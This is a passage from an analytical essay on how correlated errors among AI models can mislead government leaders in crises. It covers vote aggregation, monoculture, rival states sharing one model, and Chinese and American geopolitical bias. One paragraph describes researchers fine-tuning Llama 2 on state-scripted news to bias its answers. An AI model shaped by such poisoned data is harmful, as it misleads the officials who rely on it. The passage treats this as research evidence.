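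Models that get a question wrong can be expected to agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But shared errors can mislead a leader who counts the models' votes, whatever the cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

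The closest test to the case of the ten ministries used numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The models were small, and the questions were unrelated to war.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions about world events. By the formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs, because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. Two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief about the world.

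Answers to open-ended questions are harder to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity in meaning between models' answers to the same prompts. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, and was 81 per cent between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

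In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, which makes them look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the answer pairs they classed as expressing different ideas still exceeded the original study's main threshold for similarity. Neither team compared the models with people. The critics found a river in 80.5 per cent of their own models' metaphors, so the concentration is real, even if the original scores exaggerate it. They also found that changing the prompt could make answers more varied, which may help staff who want more options.

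Better models seem to agree more when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues found this even between models from different companies with different designs, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of it, since good models would all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong.

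Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent models. The correlation among five weaker models was only 0.20. Adjusting for how hard the weaker models found the questions hardly changed the correlation among the leading ones. A better model still makes fewer mistakes, so a leader shouldn't choose a worse one just because its errors are more independent, but consulting a second leading model adds less than its accuracy suggests.

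### Agreement inside one government

Suppose three departments each ask a different model whether the fleet will withdraw, and each model is right 80 per cent of the time (another invented figure). The cabinet initially puts the chance of withdrawal at 50 per cent, and all three models predict it. If the models' errors are independent, the chance rises to 98 per cent. If the models always give the same answer, it rises only to 80 per cent. A leader who needs 90 per cent before sending escorts would send them in the first case and wait in the second, even though the predictions are the same in both.

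When several papers agree, the cabinet can't tell from the papers whether they reached their conclusions independently. One department may use a commercial model on GenAI.mil, which offers several vendors' products, while the intelligence service uses a version of the same model under another name and the leader asks a public chatbot. The models may also have been given the same cable. If three headquarters had given the false report on the Chinese ship to three different models, all three might well have repeated that the ship carried nuclear components. An AI-written paper can also be given to another model as evidence, and that model's answer then appears to confirm the paper.

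Human advisers also make the same mistakes as one another, as the American intelligence agencies did over Cuba in September 1962 and over Iraq in 2002. The fair comparison is therefore between officials who use similar models and officials who already read the same intelligence. Nobody seems to have published how strongly errors correlate within either group on questions of war. Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human forecasting crowds, but those people are mostly strangers, and cabinet colleagues probably err together more often.

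Departments can end up in this situation by making sensible choices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool and can rank applicants with a shared algorithm or with their own less accurate evaluators. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, yet the two together can make worse hires than if both had used their own evaluators.

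The damage from ministries sharing a model may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss from monoculture in a hiring market and concludes that it seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. Ministries don't compete for applicants, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but what suits each ministry still conflicts with what suits the government. Every ministry wants the most accurate model, while the cabinet would learn more if some ministries used a slightly less accurate one that makes different errors.

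Some evidence of this comes from forecasting. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but removing it hurt the best team's performance most because its forecasts differed more from the others. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference because each could replace the other. The test had only 113 questions, and the researchers work for the forecasting company Mantic.

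### When rivals ask the same model

A shared adviser could make war between two states less likely. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war harms both sides, there should usually be some settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is that they disagree about who would win.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, so it expects to gain 60 from fighting and will accept nothing less. State B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent, so it will concede at most 50, and no deal is possible. Both leaders then consult the same model, which estimates A's chance at 55 per cent, and each moves halfway towards that figure. A's estimate falls to 62.5 per cent and B's rises to 47.5 per cent. A will now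 accept anything above 52.5 and B will concede up to 57.5, so a deal between those values is possible.

This works only if neither side has good reason to think the model is wrong, and Fearon's account explains why one side often has such a reason. States have private information about their own forces and resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. In one of his examples, from 1904, Russia's leaders and most European observers expected Russia to defeat Japan, but Japan's chief of staff privately thought the odds were even if his country attacked at once. A model trained on the newspapers of the day would have predicted a Russian victory. Japan could have corrected that prediction by revealing its plans, but the Russians would then have prepared for them.

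Fearon's second main reason for war, the commitment problem, can remain even when both sides agree on the odds. A declining state may attack now because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its greater strength in ten years. A shared model that accurately forecast the shift in power could make an early attack more tempting.

A shared blind spot could also mislead both sides at once. Each leader might ask whether the other would back down if met with firmness, and be told that they probably would. This error is plausible because models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises sometimes forecast restraint just before a devastating attack.

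Similar advice also causes trouble when safety depends on one side giving way. Suppose a model recommends standing firm in half its answers, and two leaders follow its advice. If their answers were unrelated, both would stand firm 25 per cent of the time and both would back down 25 per cent of the time. If they always received the same answer, each figure would rise to 50 per cent. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), models playing games coordinated extremely well when matching actions were rewarded, but they were worse than people at acting differently from each other when that was rewarded. The games were far simpler than a naval standoff, and leaders don't have to do what a model recommends.

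A rival government can also use a shared model to predict the advice a leader will get. Before seizing an island, its staff could ask a public chatbot a thousand times how an American president should respond, and count how often each answer appears. They wouldn't know the president's question, the system prompt or any secret documents, so the count would be a rough guide at best. The prediction would be most accurate for a leader who types a short question into an ordinary chatbot. Asking a proprietary model would leave the staff's questions on a foreign company's servers, but a government can run a freely available model on its own computers without telling anyone.

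Influencing the advice is harder but possible. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The new version gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also found that American commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. This does not prove that Beijing set out to manipulate the models. Such manipulation could also backfire, since a government that filled the web with exaggerated claims about its navy might mislead its own officials when they consulted a model trained on those claims.

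### How different are Chinese and American models?

Chinese and American models differ most on the subjects over which the two countries might fight. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to agree or disagree with statements about disputes between China and the United States, then reversed each statement so that a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. The gap was 1.50 on Taiwan and 1.08 on the South China Sea, but only 0.38 on trade and 0.14 on the role of the dollar.

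The language of the question mattered about as much as the model's country of origin. All 11 models became more pro-China when asked in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average, while the shift in Portuguese was only 0.12. An American and a Chinese official could therefore ask the same model the same question, each in their own language, and get different answers about Taiwan.

Other tests had similar results. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that Chinese models refused more of 145 political questions than non-Chinese models and gave shorter, less accurate answers, though the gaps were smaller on less sensitive subjects. The US standards agency NIST reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that 15 of 17 models treated Taiwan's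 status differently in Chinese and English, but it used only ten prompts. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, marked answers by whether they acknowledged the island's sovereignty.

The differences shrink on other subjects. *Echoes of Power* (2025) found that an American model and DeepSeek gave closely matching answers to many geopolitical questions, though DeepSeek would not discuss Taiwan. In the forecasting test by Aitchison and colleagues, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 resembled GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more than Grok 4 did. Shared training text probably explains much of this similarity, and copying may also contribute. Mahmood testified to a congressional committee that OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in February 2026 of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

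A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to how readily it recommends force. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the model that recommended nuclear threats or use most often and the one that did so least often were both Chinese. In the older CSIS test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), the most escalatory models were two from the United States and one from China.

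Very little is known about which AI models Chinese officials use. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Some Chinese local governments have adopted DeepSeek for office work. A Chinese model can also be built on an American one, as the military prototype ChatBIT was on Llama. The tenders show what military units wanted to buy, which may differ from what reaches the Politburo, and a military version may lack the public chatbot's restrictions.

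In a crisis over Taiwan, AI models might give advisers in Washington and Beijing very different accounts of who is in the right, but make similar mistakes about how a blockade would unfold. The disagreement would make compromise harder, while the shared mistakes would go unnoticed. No published test has measured the disagreement and the shared mistakes together.

### Getting more independent advice

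Using models from several vendors makes their errors slightly less correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the correlation between errors on maths and science questions was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Four answers from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent advisers, and one answer from each of four families to about 1.7. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from using different companies' models, with correlations of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini.

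Adding weaker models made more difference. When Hossain's team combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of advisers rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3 per cent of the time, against 91.5 per cent for the mixed group. The mixed group did better on a second, harder set of questions. Adding independent advisers helps only if they are also reasonably accurate.

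Departments can also start from different evidence. One team might assess the blockade from satellite photographs and another from diplomatic reports. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how much the evidence overlaps as well as which models took part. However, Li and colleagues found that models often reach the wrong conclusion when each has only some of the facts. Separate evidence is therefore best for checking a particular claim, such as what a ship is carrying, but somebody needs to see all the evidence for the final judgement.

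Human estimates made before anyone consults a model probably add more independence than a second vendor's model. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) compared predictions of how much work software projects would take. In one dataset, the errors of three statistical models correlated with one another at 0.92 on average, but with the errors of people's first estimates at only 0.31 to 0.34. If all were equally accurate, two of the models would be worth 1.04 independent advisers, and a model and a person about 1.5. These were not language models, and only one of the four datasets included human estimates. Language models also learn from what people write, so they may share some of an official's mistakes even before the official consults them.

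Officials who read a model's answer before forming their own view may move towards it. Spiro looked for such an effect among forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found none that he could separate from their ordinary learning. But his test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Busy officials may also be easier to sway than those forecasters, who were much more accurate than the models.

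A government can also measure how independent its advisers are. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing models on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Officials could use past questions that have since been settled, such as whether a state mobilised or accepted an inspection, provided the models could not have learned the answers in training. They would compare the errors made by each model and by human experts, then list the effective number of advisers in the option paper beside the number of opinions.

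With 100 questions and a measured correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.63. Ten advisers would then count as about 1.5 to 2.5 independent ones. This estimate is rough, but it is precise enough to show that a minister could not justifiably claim ten independent confirmations.

Models can all fail on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs of them predict, even when those correlations are accurate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including Chinese ones. Every model failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the correlations had predicted. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have produced a right answer to any of them. If the models had also agreed on the wrong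 answer, a leader facing such a question would have seen no sign of trouble. This is another reason to have a second reader work through the original evidence without any model, even when all the models agree.
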